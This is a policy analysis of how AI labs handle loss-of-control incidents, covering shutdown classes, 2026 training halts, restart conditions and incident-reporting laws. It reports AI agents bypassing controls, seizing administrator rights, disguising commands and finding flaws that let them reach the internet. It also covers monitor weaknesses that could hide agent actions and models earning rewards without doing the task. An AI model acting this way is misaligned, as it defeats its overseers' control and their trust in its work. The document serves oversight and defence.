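*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, is the most detailed attempt to match responses to kinds of loss of control. It considers only catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is no use if recovery is impossible, so Gruetzemacher recommends spending in advance to make such cases recoverable, for example on hardware that lets people physically shut down power supplies and on autonomous machines that act only on cryptographically authorised commands. Stronger supplies of food and medicine would also make leaders more willing to order a drastic shutdown, because the shutdown would hurt fewer people.

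If recovery is difficult but possible, the response depends on whether the loss is accidental or adversarial. In an accidental loss, no system is trying to escape control. For example, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to intervene, much as automated trading can cause a sudden market crash. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these cases, meaning automatic interruptions that people set up beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

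In an adversarial loss, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to what responders do. Responders should escalate in steps, with more senior officials authorising each successive step, and keep every measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. The framework combines the distinction between adversarial and other losses with three classes of severity.

| Class | Accidental loss: circuit breakers | Adversarial loss: escalation |
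|---|---|---|
| 0. No significant limits on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the rogue system |
| 1. Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, divided national networks, emergency controls on compute | Network shutdowns, denial of compute, a coordinated international response |
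| 2. Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries and severed cross-border links | Shutdown of power and industrial production, despite catastrophic side effects |

An adversarial case is more serious when the system is more capable and more deeply embedded in infrastructure. In accidental cases, speed and how tightly systems are linked matter instead of capability. Gruetzemacher generally advises against circuit breakers for Class 2, because a false alarm could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He also acknowledges that the lines between the classes are not sharp.

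Containment only stops the incident from growing. Responders then have to neutralise the threat before lifting the restrictions, or the original danger will return. A rogue system might have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, ready to restart when networks reopen. Both this scenario and the tools suggested for finding such copies are hypothetical.

Class 0 covers anything a developer can stop without outside help, up to the closure of one data centre. Almost every incident at a lab, including most at Level 4, would therefore fall into Class 0, so the three classes are too coarse for a lab's own response plan. They are more useful for marking when a lab has to hand over the response to a government, since no company can order a national network shutdown.

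### Can responders tell an accident from an adversary in time?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit both of Gruetzemacher's categories. They bypassed controls, seized administrator rights and disguised some of their commands, as an adversary would. But METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how a test was scored, and OpenAI believes that they messaged one another because of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. Gruetzemacher lists coordination that emerges among many agents as an accidental cause. Investigators published these conclusions more than a month after the attack, so nobody could have used them on the night of the alert.

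Mistaking an attack for an accident is worse than the reverse. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted quickly, as one would after an accident, and this let the agents carry on. Treating an accident as an attack would mainly have wasted some computing time.

Responders can check whether the activity changes when they block it, which is easier to observe than intention. A broken script usually repeats the same failed request. On 20 September 2026, after OpenAI's controls blocked an agent's direct request to an outside chatbot, the agent found another route for its questions. Closing one route is therefore not enough, although the agent's workaround does not show hostility, because any persistent problem-solver looks for alternatives.

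A lab can therefore use automatic circuit breakers in the first minutes of every incident, whatever the cause, and apply the stricter adversarial rules to the restart if the activity adapted. OpenAI's definition of misalignment also does not depend on motive. It covers any behaviour that circumvents restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

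### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Several of the 2026 halts affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The table lists the main ones.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Runs without such tools | Some code execution returned "fairly quickly", but many runs of the upcoming model Astra were on hold on 18 August | Staff judged each workload secure |
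| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks, with the largest run still on hold on 18 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, August | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and some higher-risk training exercises | Other training exercises | Several weeks for outside tests and training exercises, less for internal tests | New safeguards, and human review of some exercises |
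| OpenAI, September | All training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | A confirmed fix and further attempts to break the controls |

In their public statements, the companies do not identify who ordered any of these halts, so it is impossible to tell whether a security lead could have acted alone or had to wait for the chief executive.

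The September pause was the broadest, although the incident behind it did little damage. After some trial messages, the agent sent 18 questions to a chatbot. This would be only Level 2 on the illustrative ladder, because the agent had network access that nobody gave it but could not control training or compute. OpenAI's safety case, as quoted in Business Standard, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Other runs relied on similar controls, so OpenAI stopped far more than the affected run. The ladder needs an extra rule that if an incident shows a safeguard doesn't work, the response should cover every run that depends on it, whatever the level.

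The length of the full September pause is unclear. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause everything else, which it announced on 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October. The 11-day figure fits only if OpenAI counts from the day of the incident, so the wider pause may have lasted less than a week.

Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, considered Anthropic's measures narrower than OpenAI's August slowdown. Anthropic had flagged problems in more than 10% of its training exercises, such as ways for a model to earn rewards without doing the task. It resumed most of the exercises it had paused, but some still awaited review on 31 August. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its guardrails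 were followed. The halts show that a lab may stop work even after dropping a formal promise to do so, as Anthropic had in February. By the time it paused, however, its models had already broken into other organisations' systems.

### Developments since October

On 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, OpenAI explained the restart in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its frontier models now train without internet access. During the pause, the company had AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. It had kept a few connected services for functions such as logging and authentication, and in almost every one the agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had already tightened these environments after July, so the result suggests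 that the earlier repairs left substantial weaknesses.

OpenAI says it fixed the flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. That conclusion doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to use, or routes that the monitors would notice but staff might be slow to close.

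On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they had not verified the fixes.

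In late October, Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing revealed another interruption. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company had delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against weight theft. Delaying a run is easier than halting one, because there is no half-trained model to preserve or discard.

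OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September and expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

### Who may stop a run

In September, OpenAI's automatic stop failed. Business Standard reports that the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. That is about five times the 30 minutes allowed by a rule OpenAI had announced a month earlier. The incident happened on a Sunday, like several of the alerts in July. A lab's plan should require whoever notices that an automatic stop has failed to stop the run by hand without asking anyone.

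CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a new Anthropic classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human. Ending one task costs little, so a lab can safely automate it. Halting a large training run is more expensive, and OpenAI gives its staff half an hour to investigate first.

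For the most severe alerts, a lab could pause the training run while it investigates. Suppose the run costs $1 million a day and a real intruder would do an average of $10 million of harm in half an hour. Pausing for that half hour would cost about $21,000 in idle machines, so it would be worthwhile if more than about one alert in 480 were real. The $1 million and $10 million figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to restart a large run, but a lab could redo it with its own figures before an incident.

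The person who stops a run also needs protection from being quickly overruled. Anthropic's filing warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, so executives will feel pressure to restart. Shareholders may have little say, because the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while an independent trust can elect most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, the people who run the company would largely control how a long halt ends, which is a reason to set the conditions for restarting beforehand.

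### When someone else owns the machines

A lab that rents its compute may need the cloud operator to cut the network or the power. The operator's duties depend on the contract and applicable law, so the lab should agree on terms with the operator before a run begins. The contract should specify who may order a stop, how quickly the operator must act, and what evidence it must keep. It should also require more than one person to approve a restart.

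The operator also has to know that an order is genuine. A forged stop order wastes computing time, but a forged restart order could resume a dangerous run. So the operator could accept a stop order from any of several named people after one check, and require two people and a separate channel for a restart.

Following Gruetzemacher's principle that circuit breakers should fail safe, the lab could also send the operator of a rented site a signed permission every 15 minutes. The operator would disconnect the machines from the internet if two permissions in a row failed to arrive. This would still work if an intruder locked the lab's staff out of their own systems, provided the intruder could not also sign the permissions. However, an ordinary network fault could interrupt training.

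*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority would look for gaps between plans, such as when a lab relies on a shutdown that its cloud provider has not planned for. Organisations could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha acknowledges that companies resist fixed triggers because these limit their freedom to decide later.

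### What a halt costs

A sudden stop loses all training since the last checkpoint. If a run costs $1 million a day and saves a checkpoint every 12 hours, the loss is $250,000 on average and $500,000 at most. Saving a new checkpoint before stopping avoids the loss, but it takes time and relies on software that may be compromised. The lab could allow a few minutes to save one at Level 3 and none at Level 4.

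After that, the machines sit idle unless the lab has other work for them. An 11-day halt to such a run would cost $11 million. OpenAI reduced the waste in August by moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments first.

Permanent safeguards may be a larger burden than pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the model use it monitors. Over a year, that is equivalent to 73 days of the monitored work, compared with 25 days for the August and September pauses combined. The comparison is rough because the monitoring and the pauses did not cover exactly the same work. Still, it suggests that a pause of a few weeks is not an extraordinary burden for a lab that takes monitoring seriously.

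### Keeping the evidence

To preserve a run for study, staff should cut its network connections, suspend the programs without closing them, copy the memory and disks to separate storage, and only then switch off the machines. If they cannot suspend the programs, they should cut the power, even though this erases whatever was in memory.

They should also save the tasks, tools, messages and software versions, because these affect a model's behaviour. Even then, a replay may differ from the original. When OpenAI put its long-running model back into situations where it had misbehaved, the model did not always repeat its actions, partly because of randomness and partly because staff could not recreate the conditions exactly.

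The lab should keep the misbehaving model so that investigators can test it, but store its weights where ordinary jobs cannot load them. It should also label quarantined files so that its scheduling software will not run them, as the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July shows.

### What the lab should show before a restart

The lab should first show that its new safeguards would have caught the original incident. OpenAI did this with its long-running model by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. With the new safeguards, OpenAI caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and it judged the missed ones to be of low severity. One of these was a command that timed out but would otherwise have ended every program the model had permission to stop. An outside reviewer might have rated that as more severe.

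Replays test only known failures, so the lab also needs people or AI agents to look for new ones, as OpenAI did in September. It should also test its kill switch by ordering a live run to halt when the operating staff don't expect it. OpenAI says it improved its shutdown systems before restarting, but a kill switch that has failed once is hard to trust until it has worked several times under realistic conditions.

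Gruetzemacher suggests restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and staying in it until responders have fully verified that the threat is gone. A lab could begin with a small run, no internet access and few tools, and restore the rest in stages. OpenAI would also have limited the damage if it had done this on 7 July.

After repairing the environment, a lab still has to decide whether to continue training the same model. After the September incident, OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had already penalised the behaviour. The company lost the computing time it had spent on that model, but did not have to prove that the model would not look for another way out.

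Someone outside the lab should check this evidence before the most capable systems restart. In October, OpenAI had already been training again for three weeks when the public learned the terms of the restart, and at that point METR and Redwood still had not verified its fixes.

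## Who outside the lab must be told, and how soon?

A lab that has signed the EU's code of practice has five days to tell the European authorities if someone steals its model weights. In California, a lab usually has to report the same theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result. New York and Illinois have set the same condition in laws due to take effect in January 2027. Labs have publicly promised little beyond this, so it is mostly up to them whether to warn a government early.

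### The four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets fixed deadlines for these reports, but signing it is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show its compliance with the Act in another way.

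California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It applies to "frontier developers", which are those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow it closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, so older summaries may describe wording that never took effect.

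The table follows the legal texts: the Code, the AI Act's article on fines, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. AGORA's text is an unofficial copy of the California statute.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
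|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident to which the lab's model led, directly or indirectly | A "critical safety incident" | Same definition as California | Same definition as California |
| Deadline | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
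| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour notices | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the same exception | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General, with the same exception |
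| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU can fine a lab for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code as such. In the three states, every frontier developer must report, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

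Labs should assume that the Illinois incident-reporting requirement applies from the beginning of 2027, because the statute's section on incidents has no delayed start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among several duties after the words "beginning January 1, 2028", but in the statute that date applies to published safety frameworks and outside audits.

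### Does a theft of weights have to be reported?

Accounts of SB 53 disagree about whether a lab must report a theft of model weights that damages property but injures no one, probably because the law defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition behind the reporting duty covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, only if this "results in death or bodily injury". A second definition, in the chapter on whistleblowers, also covers property damage or loss, but that chapter uses the term only to identify which employees get special protection. The broader definition therefore protects more staff who speak up, but does not oblige a lab to report a theft that causes only property damage or loss.

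Property damage does count in one other part of the reporting definition, which covers harm from a "catastrophic risk". The damage must exceed $1 billion and come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. A person copying the weights is not such an incident. A model that copied itself out would have evaded control, but the incident would still have to cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a fall in the value of the company's shares does not count toward that total.

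A lab must also report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and any case in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception must be reported even if it injures no one, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A lab might therefore have to report a model that concealed its copying of its own weights, but might not have to report an employee who took the same files.

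New York and Illinois use the same wording on all these points. All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a checkpoint from early in training could fall outside them.

The Code is broader. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers the exfiltration of weights, whether by the model itself or by someone else, even if nobody is hurt. The five days start when the lab learns that its model was involved. The deadline applies even if the lab only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the breach.

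A signatory that kept quiet about a theft of weights would be taking a considerable legal risk, because the drafters would hardly have mentioned weight exfiltration if they had wanted to exclude ordinary theft. A reluctant lab could still dispute the duty on two grounds. First, the deadlines apply when a model's involvement "led to" the breach, and that wording is a poor fit for a thief copying files. Second, the Code gives the AI Act's definitions priority over its own, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone might not qualify.

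In the earlier example of a suspicious login, suppose the network counters had shown on Saturday morning that all two terabytes of the model had left. A signatory would have until Thursday to file its European report. In California, it would not have to report anything that week. If the thief used the model months later in an attack that injured someone, the 15 days would start when the lab discovered the injury.

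### When the clock starts

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline can start as soon as a lab learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Staff can have those facts for weeks before anyone understands them, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026. In California, a lab could then argue that it discovered nothing until its investigators reached a conclusion. That argument would be much weaker in the other two states, although nobody knows how courts will interpret either phrase.

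All four regimes accept an incomplete first report. In the three states, it needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and the lab can amend it later. The European Commission expects more at the start, including the chain of events, the harm and its victims, the model involved, the lab's response and any action the lab recommends to the authorities. The lab notes anything it does not yet know, and the root cause analysis can follow later. The lab then updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final version within 60 days after that.

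Members of the public can also report incidents to the state agencies, so a company in Hugging Face's position could file a report about another company's model. However, the agencies only have to review reports from developers.

The public will learn little from these reports, because the states exempt them from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The public therefore has no easy way to check whether OpenAI reported the July breach to California, or whether it thought it was required to.

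### How SB 53 makes a lab's own plan binding

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the lab identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. If the lab doesn't follow its framework, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum penalty as for failing to report an incident.

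A lab can therefore bind itself to more than the law requires. Suppose it promises in its framework to tell the government within 24 hours of confirming a theft of weights, the period Ortega proposed for incidents that weaken a safety claim. SB 53 would not otherwise require that report, but once the lab publishes the promise, breaking it is a violation.

However, the lab can change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could weaken a promise during an incident and explain why several weeks later, unless the framework itself forbids this.

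The law also discourages precision. A lab that promises a phone call within 24 hours is in violation if it calls an hour late, but it could defend almost any response if it had promised only to "engage with authorities as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. New York tries to reduce this vagueness by requiring labs to describe their procedures "in detail".

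Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether labs comply, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group advocates stronger rules, but the statute supports this claim. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report with redactions. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the lab, and the lab may not make payment depend on the results.

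The fines are small for companies of this size. A lab whose training run costs $1 million a day, as in the earlier examples, would lose as much from a one-day pause as from the maximum Californian penalty for one violation. The European maximum is far more likely to influence a decision, because 3% of annual revenue is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

### What labs have said about their own escalation

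In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found no information for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The labs may have had internal plans that the institute could not see. The search also took place before SB 53 came into force, when no American law required labs to publish such frameworks.

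Two of the five had made some commitment to inform governments. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information if a model reached a dangerous capability threshold and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Both commitments depend on what a model can do, so the theft of a model that the government already knew about would not trigger either. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, so its promise may have changed since.

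OpenAI told the institute in a survey that it had formal response plans with "escalation thresholds", designated response leads and on-call staff from several departments. It also said it could quickly return to an earlier version of a model worldwide, and had done so when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It did not say what the escalation thresholds were, and on-call staff did not stop the agents' run in June 2026 despite having them. Knowing that the thresholds exist therefore gives outsiders little reassurance. They need to know what the thresholds are and whether staff must act on them.

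The Chinese developer Z.ai gave a more specific answer. It claimed to have a documented emergency plan with an activation threshold, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also reported a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats, and at least one full live drill in the previous year. These are the company's own statements, but a regulator could check each of them, which is hard with OpenAI's statements.

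Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about software flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice. The institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares information about incidents with other companies.

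Stelling and colleagues examined labs' promises in more depth. They scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close many of their gaps by adopting what a competitor already does.

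The governance results are the most relevant to incident response, because someone has to have the authority to escalate. The median governance score was 20%, against 75% for a company that adopted every best practice. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

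These scores rate written frameworks, and a company might respond to an emergency better than its framework suggests or ignore the framework. The scoring also involves judgement, and labs have revised their frameworks since 2025. Labs with vague frameworks can't easily blame a lack of guidance, though, because METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for labs, already included a section on being ready for serious incidents.

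### The Australian Medicare portal case

A case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows why the starting point for a notification deadline matters. The portal was accessed in June 2026, and the access became known in August. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, and a hearing followed in October.

Notice came between 10 and 40 days after discovery, depending on the exact day of discovery in August. That was slower than the Code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. It would have met California's 15-day deadline only if discovery came on or after 26 August. This comparison is only about speed, because the state deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the definition, and reading data on a government portal would not normally injure anyone.

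For the Australian government, the delay was much longer, at 72 to 101 days from the access to the notice. For most of that time, officials could not have warned patients or looked for the weakness. None of the four regimes sets a deadline that runs from the access, so a lab with poor monitoring can miss an intrusion for months and still report it on time.

None of the four would have directed the notice to Canberra either. Each requires reports to its own authorities, and none generally requires a lab to inform the organisation whose system its model entered. Local privacy law or a contract may require this, but a lab whose agents can reach computers anywhere in the world cannot look up every country's rules during an emergency. It should plan to tell the owner of an affected system directly, regardless of what the law requires.

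### Early notice or accurate notice?

The July 2026 breach is good evidence for telling others early. OpenAI and Hugging Face found out they were investigating the same attack because OpenAI got in touch before it had a complete account.

Early explanations can be wrong, as OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive apparently was. A first notice should therefore report what staff have observed, such as an account name, a time and an amount of data, and leave the motive for later.

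Early notice is most valuable when a government can do something that the lab cannot. An intelligence agency may recognise the intruder's methods or know that the same group is inside another lab. Police can ask a court for access to a server the thief rented. OpenAI did not have such help after the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum. The legal deadlines are too long for this purpose, because a thief may need only hours to copy a model, and are better suited to making sure that a government eventually finds out.

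Reporting too much too early would also be a problem. Officials who receive a report of every suspicious login at every lab will soon stop reading the reports. They might also act on a false one, for example by accusing a foreign government of theft when a faulty backup triggered the alert.

Each report creates another copy of sensitive information that could leak. California can share incident reports with its legislature, the governor and the federal government, although it must first "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets. An exemption from public-records law does not protect the reports from hackers or indiscreet officials. The lab can reduce the risk by leaving unrepaired flaws and the location of its weights out of the first notice and explaining them in person. It should also avoid sending the notice through an email system that the intruder may be reading.

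*Legal exposure* gives company lawyers a reason to wait, since an early admission could later appear in a lawsuit. The state laws remove some of this pressure. They forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those made in good faith and reasonable at the time, so a report that clearly labels its guesses should be safer than a confident one. New York and Illinois also give private citizens no right to sue under these laws, although people may still sue on other grounds. Keeping quiet is also legally risky if investigators later find that staff knew enough to report.

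When a lab suspects an insider, a quiet inquiry might last a week, longer than the 72-hour or five-day reporting deadlines. Since the reports are confidential, the lab can usually file one on time without revealing the inquiry to its staff. It should tell the agency that the suspect does not know about the inquiry, and name one person to contact.

The table adds notification to the illustrative ladder. The deadlines are again guesses, and they supplement the legal duties.

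| Situation | Whom to tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's model or staff may have entered someone else's system | The owner of that system | Within an hour of identifying the owner |
| Level 3: an intruder has reached weights, training or the systems that control compute | A government security agency, by phone | Within 24 hours |
| Level 4: the weights have probably left, or a model or job will not stop | The same agency and other labs | Within an hour |
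| Any level: the intruder used a flaw in software that others also run | The maker of the software, then other labs | The same day |

New York and Illinois will require large developers to give the state the names of three contacts, so that officials can reach them. To report a breach, a lab needs a similar list of officials who answer at weekends, and it should test the phone numbers in its exercises.

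Labs should also be able to withdraw a warning easily. The state AI laws let a lab amend its report, but they do not provide the leniency that nuclear plants can expect when they retract a notification. Until they do, a lab could agree with its government contacts beforehand that its first call is provisional and that it will confirm or withdraw the warning within a day.

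## Would the escalation rules catch the events they are meant for?

Escalation rules would probably catch a sudden, severe incident with a clear cause. They could miss a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone, or a series of small breaches that are serious only when taken together. They could also set off so many false alarms that staff stop responding. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from one small study of AI incidents and from drills at American nuclear plants.

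### Ten incidents, eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten cases. They knew of no earlier work that had tested such rules on real incidents. They drew 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and other sectors, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor checks in order.

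| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? |
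| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to work together? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

The assessor reaches one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means countries need to coordinate their response, *alert* means they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means they don't need to act together. An incident that meets criterion 3 escalates at once, even if nobody has been hurt. Any other incident generally has to cause severe harm and spread across borders to escalate. A near miss leads to an alert.

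The rules ignore intent, because assessors don't need it to decide and can rarely establish it early, as the July 2026 breach showed.

For each case, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the rules would have triggered escalation, which criterion would have been met, and what evidence available at the time would have shown this. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

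| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Severe harm when grouped |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe harm when grouped |
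| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
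| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A linked Russian network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The paper's account of the two grouped cases is hard to follow. Gomez and colleagues report that both escalated because their combined harm was severe, but also that neither reached the severe level in any single category of harm and that the rules cannot add scores across categories. The assessors may therefore have relied on their own judgement where the written rules were insufficient.

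None of the ten incidents was a theft of weights, but such a theft might expose a flaw in the order of the criteria. If a person used a stolen password to take the weights, AI would be the target of the theft but not its cause. An assessor who read criterion 1 literally would discard the incident before reaching criterion 3, which lists weight theft. Gomez and colleagues clearly want such a theft to escalate, and they could fix the problem by moving criterion 3 to the top.

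The study cannot show how often the rules would miss a real incident. The same people wrote the rules, chose the cases and judged the outcomes, and they acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. They also tested a decision for governments, which comes much later than an on-call engineer's decision about an odd login. For example, the school shooting case fell outside the study's rules, but a lab would want its own rules to catch it because OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's conversations.

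### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current rules that lead to missed incidents. They trace most of the failures to triggers that lack clear definitions or that nobody has the data to check. For example, if a lab's trigger is that an unauthorised user opened files containing weights, staff have to know whether an adapter or an early checkpoint counts, and they need storage records that show who opened the files. If either is missing, the trigger will not work, even if it is well written.

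*Waiting for confirmed harm* causes the most trouble in cases of weight theft. A thief might copy a model in January and first use it to hurt someone in July, so a rule that requires an injury would trigger the response six months late. The lab might never connect the injury to the theft, because the stolen model would be running on machines the lab cannot monitor.

Gomez and colleagues would escalate before any harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Weight theft clearly meets the first and last. Whether severe harm is likely is more debatable, since a thief might only want a cheap commercial model. But the lab cannot know the thief's motive on the first day, and a false warning does far less damage than a late one if the list of such triggers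 stays short.

The study treats California's rule on deceptive models as the only current trigger that does not require confirmed harm. This overlooks the EU's code of practice, which expressly covers weight exfiltration, although a lab could dispute how broadly that duty applies.

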